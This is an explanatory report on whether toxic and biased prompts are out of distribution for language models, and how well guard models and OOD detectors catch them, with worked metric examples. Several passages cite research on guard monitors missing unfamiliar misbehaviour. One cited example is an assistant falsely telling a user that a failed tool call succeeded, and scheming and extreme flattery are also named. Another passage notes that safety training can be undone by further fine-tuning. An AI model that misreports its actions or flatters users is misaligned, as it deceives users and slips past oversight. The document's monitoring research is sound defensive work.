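# Whether biased and toxic prompts are out of distribution for language models, and how well detectors find them

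## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. It learns those probabilities from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive or prejudiced, so models can produce such text too, and some prompts (the text a user supplies) bring it out more reliably than others. Developers commonly use a guard model to check the deployed model's inputs or outputs for unsafe text. A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text.

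A guard model is weak because it learns only the harms its developers thought to include. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on data that left out certain kinds of misbehaviour, then tested them on those kinds. The guards often missed them. In one example, every call to an outside program in the training data succeeds and counts as safe. When a call fails at test time and the assistant tells the user that it worked, the guard lets the conversation through. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead measures how far a text lies from the training data, and it flags the conversation because the error message is unfamiliar.

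If toxic or biased prompts look statistically unusual, a detector trained only on safe text could flag them, and nobody would have to collect examples of harm or keep the collection up to date. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest form of this idea. It proposes learning the distribution of acceptable prompts and treating any significant deviation as a potential threat. The paper argues that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out of distribution because they must depart from natural language to work. That is plausible for a string of garbled characters engineered to get round a model's safety training, but much less obvious for an insult, which is common natural language.

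Toxicity depends on a text's content, while unusualness depends on the texts it is compared with. Neither implies the other, so the claim that toxic prompts are out of distribution needs testing. Feng and colleagues, for example, machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili to get text that was harmless but unusual. Toxic text can also be ordinary if the comparison texts contain plenty of it.

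### Toxic, biased and eliciting prompts

Work on this subject often runs together three properties of a prompt that can come apart.

A *toxic prompt* itself contains rude, hateful or threatening language. In research, "toxic" usually means that an automatic classifier gave the text a high score. For most of the past decade, the standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a comment from 0 to 1 based on how likely it is to count as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers commonly use 0.5 as the threshold for calling text toxic.

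*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and finds its toxicity score a weaker measure than its popularity suggests. The API scores a short text without information about the speaker, target or conversation. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and the paper criticises studies that use a score for one as a measure of the other without saying so. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs only until December 31, 2026, after which nobody can use it to rescore old data.

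A *biased prompt* expresses or invites a stereotype, or unfair treatment of a social group. It can be polite, as in "Write a scene with a surgeon and a nurse, and make sure he is patient with her", which assigns the jobs by sex. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe bias as a systematic skew that produces harm, including stereotyping, and say that calling something biased requires specifying who is harmed and how. They also note that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs target stereotypes, while RealToxicityPrompts targets toxicity. But their out-of-distribution test of "high-bias" prompts uses RealToxicityPrompts, so its result applies more directly to toxic language than to stereotypes.

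An *eliciting prompt* tends to draw a biased or toxic continuation from a model, whether or not the prompt itself looks biased or toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) sampled 25 continuations per prompt from several language models. GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. Some of the non-toxic prompts that drew toxic text from every model merely contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". A detector given only the prompt has no toxic wording to find in such cases, so its success at finding toxic prompts is not evidence that it can find eliciting ones.

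### Distributions, and ways of falling outside them

Here, a distribution assigns a probability to every possible text. Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary prompts, so a detector works from a *reference set*, a sample of text that it treats as normal. A new prompt is *in distribution* if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the reference set, and *out of distribution* (OOD) if that is unlikely. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the sources of the reference set and the new texts. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) posed the detection problem as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. A detector gives each prompt an *OOD score*, which is higher the less the prompt resembles the reference set, and flags the prompt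 if the score passes a threshold.

Theory gives the best possible score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set it out as a likelihood ratio,

s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

where p_ood(x) is the probability of text x under the distribution to catch and p_id(x) its probability under the normal one. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD texts at the same rate of false alarms. A detector that has learned only from safe text has no direct estimate of the numerator. Suppose a threat in English and a recipe in Swahili are equally improbable under its reference set. If it scores by that probability alone, they get the same score, although the full ratio would tell them apart. Doing without harmful examples has this price, and how much it costs depends on how many harmless oddities turn up in practice.

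Texts can also depart from a reference set in different respects. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into a semantic part φ_s(x) and a background part φ_b(x), and assume that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) · p(φ_b(x)).

Semantic features vary with the label that a classifier is meant to predict, and background features do not. If a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has a reference set of film reviews and is given book reviews, the change is a *background shift*, because words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise while "book" replaces "movie". If a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers, a kind of request absent from its reference set, the shift is *semantic*. Real cases usually mix the two, and the authors classify them by whichever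 dominates. Research on images uses a related term, covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs that does not change the relation between input and label.

When the label is "toxic" or "safe", a detector should pick up a semantic shift, such as the difference between "Thanks, that fixed it" and "Get lost, you moron" on the same forum. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives tweets and Wikipedia comments as an example of a background difference, which exists even when both collections contain toxic and safe texts. The paper also points out that a background difference can be as crude as length. Reviews in one film dataset, IMDB, average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reviews in another, SST-2, average 19,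 so length alone separates them well. A test that compares long, tidy safe prompts with short toxic fragments has the same flaw, because a detector could score very well on it by responding only to length.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call new texts *far OOD* when they come from a different domain than the reference set, as when the reference set is film-review sentences and the new text is "Who was the first American in space?" *Near OOD* texts come from the same domain but belong to another class, such as "I would like to make a transfer" and "What is in my bank accounts?" Near cases are typically harder to detect. A polite and an abusive comment under the same news article would also be a near case, and this is closer to what a guard has to classify in use than a news comment compared with a short story. Shen and colleagues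 instead call a dataset far OOD if a detector separates it from the reference set well enough. Under that definition, the same pair of datasets can be far for one detector and near for another, and calling a dataset "far" no longer explains why detection was easy.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the evidence on toxic prompts comes from a dataset that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took the prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus with about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The prompts are therefore natural web text rather than attacks that someone composed.

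The authors cut the documents into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each with Perspective API. They then sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They needed equal samples because only about 2% of documents in the corpus score 0.5 or more. After filtering out non-English text, they split each sentence in the middle into a prompt and a continuation, and scored each half with Perspective.

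The resulting dataset has 99,016 prompts with a mean length of 11.7 tokens. Of these, 21,744 count as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. Half of the sampled full sentences were toxic, but only about 22% of the prompts are, because the offensive words are usually in one half of a sentence. More than half of the toxic sentences therefore contributed a prompt that counts as non-toxic. The prompts counted as non-toxic are not a random sample of harmless writing, since tens of thousands of them are openings that a human writer finished with something toxic.

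The number of toxic prompts also depends on when they are scored, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, a little over half the original number. Around 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Testing a detector against the published labels therefore measures how well it reproduces the 2020 classifier's labels, including those for borderline cases.

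### AUROC and FPR@95, worked by hand

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results, and ten invented scores are enough to show how both work. Suppose a detector gives these OOD scores to five safe and five toxic prompts:

| Prompts | OOD scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.85 |
| Toxic | 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 |

*AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of toxic prompts caught against the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting a tie as half. Five toxic and five safe prompts make 25 pairs. The toxic prompt at 0.35 outscores three safe prompts, those at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80 outscore four each, and the one at 0.90 outscores all five. So 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 =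 20 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

*FPR@95*, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of toxic ones. In this example, catching four of the five toxic prompts gives only 80% recall, so the detector must catch all five, which requires a threshold of 0.35. Two of the five safe prompts, with scores of 0.40 and 0.85, are also flagged at that threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%.

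A few hard cases can change FPR@95 much more than AUROC. If the toxic prompt at 0.35 scored 0.05 instead and the other scores stayed the same, AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.68, but FPR@95 would rise from 40% to 100%, because a threshold low enough to catch that prompt flags everything. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but an FPR@95 that would make it unusable as a filter.

The second measure, FPR@95, depends on which class is treated as positive. The calculation above treats toxic prompts as positive and gives 40%. Some papers treat the safe or in-distribution texts as positive instead. The threshold then has to accept 95% of safe prompts, which in the example means all five, up to a score of 0.85. The false positive rate becomes the share of toxic prompts that pass as safe, which is four of the five, or 80%, for the same detector and scores. AUROC stays at 0.80, provided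 the direction of the score flips along with the classes.

Both conventions are widely used. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as positive. Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count in-distribution images as positive. Arora and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use the same abbreviation, FAR95, for opposite quantities, although the later paper adopts the earlier one's categories of shift. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers that never state which class is positive, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another but switch between the conventions without explanation. For someone running a filter, one version measures how many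 harmless users the filter would turn away, and the other measures how much toxic text it would let through.

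## Choosing the distribution to compare against

Whether a toxic prompt is out of distribution depends on which texts it is compared with. "The training distribution" can mean the web text from which a model learned to predict words, the smaller set of examples that later taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the messages that one application normally receives, or the reference set given to a detector.

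The invented sentence opening "The mayor is a lying idiot, and everyone who voted for him" is about as long as those in RealToxicityPrompts. It is rude, but its grammar, vocabulary and topic are typical of comment sections.

### The pretraining corpus

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebText, an open but inexact copy of GPT-2's corpus, so their toxic prompts come from nearly the same source as GPT-2's pretraining text. The two collections cover different periods, and about 29% of their documents overlap.

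RealToxicityPrompts scored both collections with Perspective API in 2020 and rated 2.1% of documents in the open copy and 4.3% in GPT-2's own corpus as toxic. The higher figure is surprising because OpenAI had left out pages linked from a list of offensive forums. GPT-2's corpus still contained at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

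A share of 2% or 4% is small, but rare text is not the same as out-of-distribution text. Let π be the toxic share of a corpus. The probability of a text x under the whole corpus is then

p(x) = (1 − π) · p_safe(x) + π · p_toxic(x) ≥ π · p_toxic(x).

A model that had learned this distribution exactly would give a toxic text at least π times the probability that the text has within toxic writing alone. The penalty for being toxic is at most log₂(1/π) bits, or 5.6 bits when π is 2.1%, and it applies once to the whole text rather than to each word. The small model that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on clean web text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* needed about 3.75 bits per token on a sample of the open copy. At that rate, a prompt of average length needs about 44 bits, whatever its tone. Rudeness would therefore make the opening about the mayor only slightly less probable.

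GPT-2's own output fits this estimate. Gehman and colleagues generated text from the model with no prompt and found a 33% chance that at least one of 25 texts would be toxic. If the attempts are independent, about 1.6% of single texts were toxic, close to the rate in the open copy. The sampling method also discarded the least probable words at each step, so the toxic texts did not come from sampling those words.

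Two years later, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a Meta model whose training text included Reddit comment threads. The model continued RealToxicityPrompts with toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM did, and it recognised hate speech better than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media text had made the model more familiar with toxic language, and so more likely to produce and detect it. They also suggested that GPT-3 might have done worse at detection because of safety controls added to its public interface.

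Li and colleagues later ran a controlled version of this comparison. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan made up 10% of the data, the average toxicity of the model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31 to 46 on a 100-point scale. The models also became better at recognising toxic statements as the 4chan share grew. They had only about a billion parameters, but the result supports the suspicion about OPT.

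GPT-2 and OPT are old models, and newer corpora are cleaned differently. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a very large public crawl of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora built from it. They separated toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss it, such as a news report on a riot.

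| Corpus | All toxic pages | Hate and violence | Sexual harm | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

"Toxic" is broader here than in Perspective's scores, since it includes health disinformation, advice on self-harm and guides to fraud. The column for hate and violence is closer to the subject of this report, though the labelling found only 61% of the toxic pages in that category on a hand-labelled test set. C4 and FineWeb both have far less toxic sexual content than the raw crawl, but no less hate and violence.

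Measurements from 2026 differ just as much with the unit and the classifier. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39% of sentences in BabyLM, a deliberately small training corpus, are toxic or hateful. Two other projects counted documents after removing low-quality pages, and their figures are lower. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus from which the developers set apart 2.9 million toxic documents and kept 372 million, so the toxic share was about 0.8%. For the Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the share was 0.6%. These figures do not form a trend, but none is close to zero. Even at 0.3%, the penalty in the formula above is at most 8.4 bits.

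### What filtering removes

Filtering reduces the toxic share, but the penalty grows slowly. Removing half of the toxic text adds one bit to the penalty, and removing nine tenths adds 3.3 bits. These figures assume that the filter removes all kinds of toxic text at the same rate. A word list, however, removes every passage containing a listed word, which can put that word out of distribution for the model. A list of sexual vocabulary, such as the one used for C4, would not remove text containing "lying idiot", though.

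Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions named people. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions. Filters that select for quality removed far more, but they were poor at removing harmful text. One used a classifier trained to distinguish the open copy of GPT-2's corpus from random web pages. It dropped 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

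Only 55% of all sentences survived, so the harmful ones were more likely than average to pass. This filter works much like an OOD detector with OpenWebText as its reference set, and by its standard, harmful sentences were more typical than the rest. A similar filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the harmful ones. The filters judged whole documents, so these results may reflect the kinds of pages where harmful sentences appear more than their wording. Still, if harmful text were out of distribution for these sources, one would expect the filters to keep a smaller share of it than of other text.

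Filters also remove text that people consider harmless. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guard models and asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, while the filters often missed explicit hate speech. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% does not estimate the filters' error rate on a whole corpus.

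Some of the errors affect particular groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual-vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Filtering a corpus with that list would remove some harmless text about transgender people. An OOD detector based on that corpus could then classify harmless prompts about them as out of distribution.

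Developers disagree on how much toxic text to remove from training data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The share removed is the same however toxic a language's web pages are. The BabyLM experiment removed every sentence classified as toxic, and the resulting model was significantly less biased but performed slightly worse. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the reduction in bias. Toxic prompts could plausibly be out of distribution for a model trained without the toxic sentences, at least if they are of a kind the classifier recognised.

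Mohri and Duchi (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that pretraining with plenty of computing power and limited data worked best without any filtering. Developers who act on that finding will leave more toxic text in their training data.

Anyone can check how common a phrase is in an open corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the search tool Infini-gram to count harmful phrases per million tokens in their training data. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models' training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any filtering of harmful pretraining data.

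### The instruction and safety training data

In post-training, developers train a pretrained model further on examples of instructions and good answers, often including refusals of harmful requests. Guard models usually go through a similar stage, because they too start as pretrained models.

Feng and colleagues argue that this later data is the relevant comparison for safety. They accept that pretraining corpora may already contain the kinds of misbehaviour in their tests, but they think a guard model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from post-training. A case can therefore be familiar from pretraining and still be new to the guard model. For example, a model can continue the sentence about the mayor fluently because it has learned from thousands like it, but learning from those sentences does not teach it that a guard should flag this one.

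Their guards do behave this way. They caught 91% of unsafe conversations when the kind was in their training data and 39% on average when it was left out. The authors also trained guards on six of the seven missing kinds and tested them on the seventh. The broader training data itself improved detection a lot for some kinds, such as scheming, but little for most.

Experiments by Maini and colleagues support one part of the argument and contradict another. They pretrained models on different mixtures of data, then gave them nearly the same safety training. Right after that training, all the models refused almost every harmful request, which suggests that post-training does set a model's immediate behaviour. Training the models a little further on school mathematics problems then revealed a difference from pretraining that the safety training had hidden. The model with ordinary pretraining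 complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, against 8.4% for a model whose pretraining data included rewritten harmful text, refusals, moral lessons and warning tags.

Removing harmful text was not enough to get this benefit. After the mathematics training, a model pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, more than the model trained on unfiltered text. The authors think the filtered model had too little exposure to unsafe patterns to learn how to respond to them.

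Li and colleagues also found that the effect of post-training depends on the pretraining data. They applied the same method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to models pretrained with different amounts of 4chan data. Afterwards, the model with 10% 4chan data was less toxic than the model with none, with average toxicity scores of 13.0 and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Research on models' internal activations gives more direct evidence that models represent some of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests before post-training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect harmful requests using four pretrained models. The probes worked about as well on later versions of those models that had gone through further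 training.

The probes may be detecting little more than vocabulary. On an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts rely on trigger words and patterns of instruction, and that simple methods based on short word sequences perform comparably. Models may learn to recognise violent or abusive language in pretraining, and learn much of the judgement about when such language is a problem in post-training. This claim is weaker than saying that safety comes mostly from post-training, but it fits the evidence better.

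Even if Feng and colleagues are right, toxic prompts may still be in distribution for post-training data. Their argument concerns failures that developers did not anticipate, and insults are among the harms that developers are most likely to anticipate. One of the guard models that Stranisci and colleagues tested has a category for "representation and toxicity". Feng and colleagues had to build a restricted training set because existing guard models learn from such large safety datasets that finding a real gap is hard. They then used a language model to check samples of the training data for each behaviour they had left out, and it usually found matches in less than 1%. Showing that toxic prompts are new to a particular safeguard would require a similar check of its training data.

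Whether biased and toxic prompts are out of distribution can change if only safe data counts as normal. Feng and colleagues fitted their OOD detectors only on conversations labelled safe. An insult is then unusual because the labels were used to exclude insults from that data.

The format matters too. Post-training data mostly consists of complete requests and answers, and the opening about the mayor is half a sentence. A detector may well flag it as unusual, but it would probably also flag "The mayor is a former teacher, and everyone who voted for him". The difference in format is what the previous section called a background shift, so flagging the opening would not show that the detector had responded to the insult.

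### The traffic of one application

The developer of an application may care more about what users normally send than about how the model was trained. An assistant that books flights rarely receives messages about mayors, so the insult to the mayor would be unusual there, but so would a polite question about the mayor. "Your airline is run by idiots, where is my bag?" is also toxic, but it is on topic and probably arrives every day. For a tool that helps a newspaper review its readers' comments, the insult to the mayor is routine. Zhang and colleagues similarly noted that OPT's strong awareness of toxic language could be desirable or not, depending on the application.

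"Expected" traffic can mean the messages a developer predicts or the messages a developer wants. The developer of almost any public service would predict some abuse. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive or toxic. At those rates, a service with 100,000 messages a day would receive between 100 and 3,000 abusive ones. These messages are out of distribution only if "expected" means "wanted", and the developer has to decide what is wanted because measuring the traffic can't determine it.

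Toxicity rates in web text are also a poor guide to any particular service. Labeling a random sample of the application's own messages is the direct way to find out how many are toxic, and of what kind.

### The reference set given to a detector

A detector's reference set may come from one of these three distributions or from elsewhere. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, want it to consist of acceptable prompts. Calling toxic prompts out of distribution then means that they differ from prompts that somebody judged acceptable.

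The same detector could give the sentence about the mayor very different scores depending on the reference set. Non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts match the sentence in source, length and form, so it differs from them mainly in being abusive. If the reference set is instead made up of long, polite requests to an assistant, the sentence could get a high score because of its length alone.

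If the reference set is a random sample of web pages, it already contains toxic text. A thousand documents would include about 43 toxic ones at the rate measured in GPT-2's corpus, or about 21 at the rate in the open copy of that corpus.

Adding a few examples to a detector's reference set can greatly change its results. One detector that Feng and colleagues tested, in combination with a guard model, flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to its reference set, it flagged 7.6%. Adding 20 insults would likewise make further insults look more normal, though the effect would probably be smaller because toxic writing is more varied than machine-translated Swahili.

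Building the reference set therefore means removing toxic text, which requires a toxicity classifier or a person's judgment of what is toxic. A detector trained only on safe examples still relies on knowledge of toxicity, because that knowledge was used to choose the examples. Any mistakes in that choice, such as leaving out harmless text about transgender people, affect the detector's scores.

Toxic text may be easier to detect against a safe reference set when it is well represented in the model's pretraining data. Many detectors compare prompts using a language model's activations, so pretraining determines which differences they can detect, and the reference set determines which of those count as unusual. Li and colleagues found that linear probes separated toxic from harmless text slightly better in a model trained with 4chan data than in one trained without it. They did not test OOD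 detectors, but the finding suggests that these could also benefit from toxic pretraining data when the reference set is safe. A detector's success at flagging toxic text would then not show whether that text was rare in pretraining.

| Distribution | Are toxic prompts OOD for it? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Usually not, because toxic text is a small but regular part of web corpora. They could be if developers removed nearly all of it. | Toxicity rates in the corpus after filtering, and counts of similar phrases in it |
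| Instruction and safety training data | Probably not if the data includes labelled toxic examples. They can be if only the safe examples count as normal. | A search of the training data for toxic prompts, with format checked separately |
| Expected traffic of one application | It depends on the application, and on whether "expected" means predicted or wanted. | A labelled random sample of the application's messages |
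| Reference set given to a detector | It depends on what the set contains. They can be if its builder removed toxic text. | Scores for toxic and safe prompts that match in source, topic, length and format |

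## Computing an OOD score for a prompt

Besides a reference set, a detector needs a rule that turns a prompt into one number. The rule can use the probability a language model assigns to each token of the prompt, or the model's activations, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers computed at every token and layer. Perplexity and the likelihood ratio use the probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and one-class models use activations, usually condensed into one list per prompt, called an embedding. The energy score uses the outputs of a classifier.

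Several of the original papers define a score that decreases as an input becomes more unusual. The formulas below reverse the sign of those scores, so a higher score always means a more unusual prompt.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x with T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

The detector runs the prompt through the model to get the probability of each token given the ones before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The detector averages the surprisals and raises the base of the logarithm to that average to get the perplexity. An average of 4 bits per token gives a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16, the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens at every step.

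The model has to be trained on the reference set before it can score prompts. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in safe conversations, then used its perplexity on new conversations as the OOD score. Without this fine-tuning, perplexity measures how unusual a prompt is relative to the pretraining corpus, where toxic text is usually common enough to be in distribution.

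The main weakness of this score is that it averages surprisal over all tokens, so one unusual token has little effect in a long prompt. Suppose a harmless prompt has 200 tokens, each with a surprisal of 4 bits. Replacing one token with a slur that has a surprisal of 14 bits (a probability of about 1 in 16,000) raises the mean to (199 × 4 + 14) / 200 = 4.05 bits and the perplexity from 16 to 16.6. A polite question about an obscure branch of chemistry could easily score higher. In a ten-token prompt, the same slur would raise the mean to 5 bits and double the perplexity to 32.

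A slur shifts the average more in a short prompt, but averages over short prompts are also noisier. If surprisal varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 bits, the mean over 12 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.87 bits. The slur adds 0.83 bits to the mean, about one standard deviation, and a rare surname or a typing error can add as much. Over 200 tokens, the standard deviation falls to 0.21 bits, but the slur's effect falls faster, to 0.05 bits.

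Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in their tests. Perplexity helped with extremely flattering replies, in which many tokens were improbable, but not with an assistant's misuse of a tool, because only a few tokens in the conversation were odd. Using the highest surprisal in the prompt instead of the mean would avoid the dilution, but any unusual name would then trigger the detector.

### Why a likely text need not be typical

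Perplexity also relies on the assumption that texts from the reference distribution get higher likelihoods than texts from elsewhere, which is not always true. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the best-known counterexample, which groups led by Nalisnick and Choi found in 2018. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

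Something similar happens with text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When they used the perplexity of its summaries as the OOD score, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The model was on average more certain of its summaries of the unfamiliar articles.

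One explanation, which *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes to both Choi's and Nalisnick's groups, is that likelihood differs from typicality. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and somebody tosses it 100 times. The single most likely sequence is 100 heads, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is billions of times less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences. Between 85 and 95 heads appear in about 94% of attempts, so 100 heads is good evidence of a different coin.

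The *typical set* makes this precise. It contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy H, which is the average surprisal to expect from the source:

| −(1/T) · log p(x) − H | ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For the coin, H is 0.47 bits per toss, while the run of 100 heads has only 0.15. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls inside the typical set, even though the likeliest sequence can lie outside it. A detector can use the idea by flagging prompts whose average surprisal is far from the reference set's average in either direction. Such a detector would catch a single word repeated fifty times, which plain perplexity would rate as extremely normal.

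A two-sided test helps less with insults. "You are so stupid" consists of common words in a common order, so a plain perplexity score could rank it among the most ordinary prompts. A two-sided test would flag it only if it were unusually predictable. A toxic prompt of average predictability passes both tests, because average surprisal doesn't measure what a text means.

The same effect shows up in embeddings. In a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with 1,024 dimensions and variance 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √1024 = 32 units away from it. Ganguly and colleagues measured the distance of 10,000 safe instructions from their average embedding. The distances closely followed the distribution this theory predicts, with 90% of the instructions in a thin shell and the middle nearly empty. A prompt with exactly the average embedding would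 therefore resemble none of the reference prompts, but a score based on distance from the average would rate it as perfectly normal.

### The likelihood ratio between two models

Ren and colleagues tried to recognise bacteria from new classes by their DNA. When they used the likelihood from a model trained on known classes as the score, the AUROC was only 0.63. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of Gs and Cs in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria but does little to identify their class. They suggest that very frequent words such as "the" and "of" affect likelihood in a similar way in text.

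Their remedy in 2019 was to train a second model that learns only the background, and to compare the two:

s(x) = log p_background(x) − log p_reference(x).

The background model is trained on a deliberately damaged copy of the reference set, in which letters are replaced with random other letters at a fixed rate. Rates of 10% to 20% usually worked well. The damage destroys specific patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. If both models give the background part of a text about the same probability, that part cancels in the subtraction, and only the specific part affects the score. The result has the same form as the ideal ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x) from the first section, with the background model's probability in place of the unknown numerator.

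A general language model can also serve as the background. Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, left GPT-2 unchanged and trained only a prefix, a set of vectors placed in front of the text that steers the model towards the reference set. Their score is the ratio of a text's likelihoods with and without the prefix. With film reviews as the reference set and business reviews as the unfamiliar texts, it reached an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.89 for the perplexity of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. On requests to a voice assistant, where the unfamiliar texts had purposes not found in the reference set, the figures were 0.93 and 0.91. Perplexity with the prefix did worse than the ratio on those requests, so using the ratio accounts for some of the gain.

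For toxic text, the ratio solves the problem of rare but harmless words, since a rare surname is improbable under both models and mostly cancels. It does not solve dilution. Suppose that adapting the reference model to safe text lowers the surprisal of each ordinary token by 0.2 bits but raises that of a slur by 6 bits. A clean prompt of 200 tokens then favours the reference model by 40 bits, and one with a slur favours it by 199 × 0.2 − 6 = 33.8 bits, the same score as a clean prompt of 169 tokens. In a ten-token prompt, the slur changes the score from 2 bits in favour of the reference model to 4.2 bits against it.

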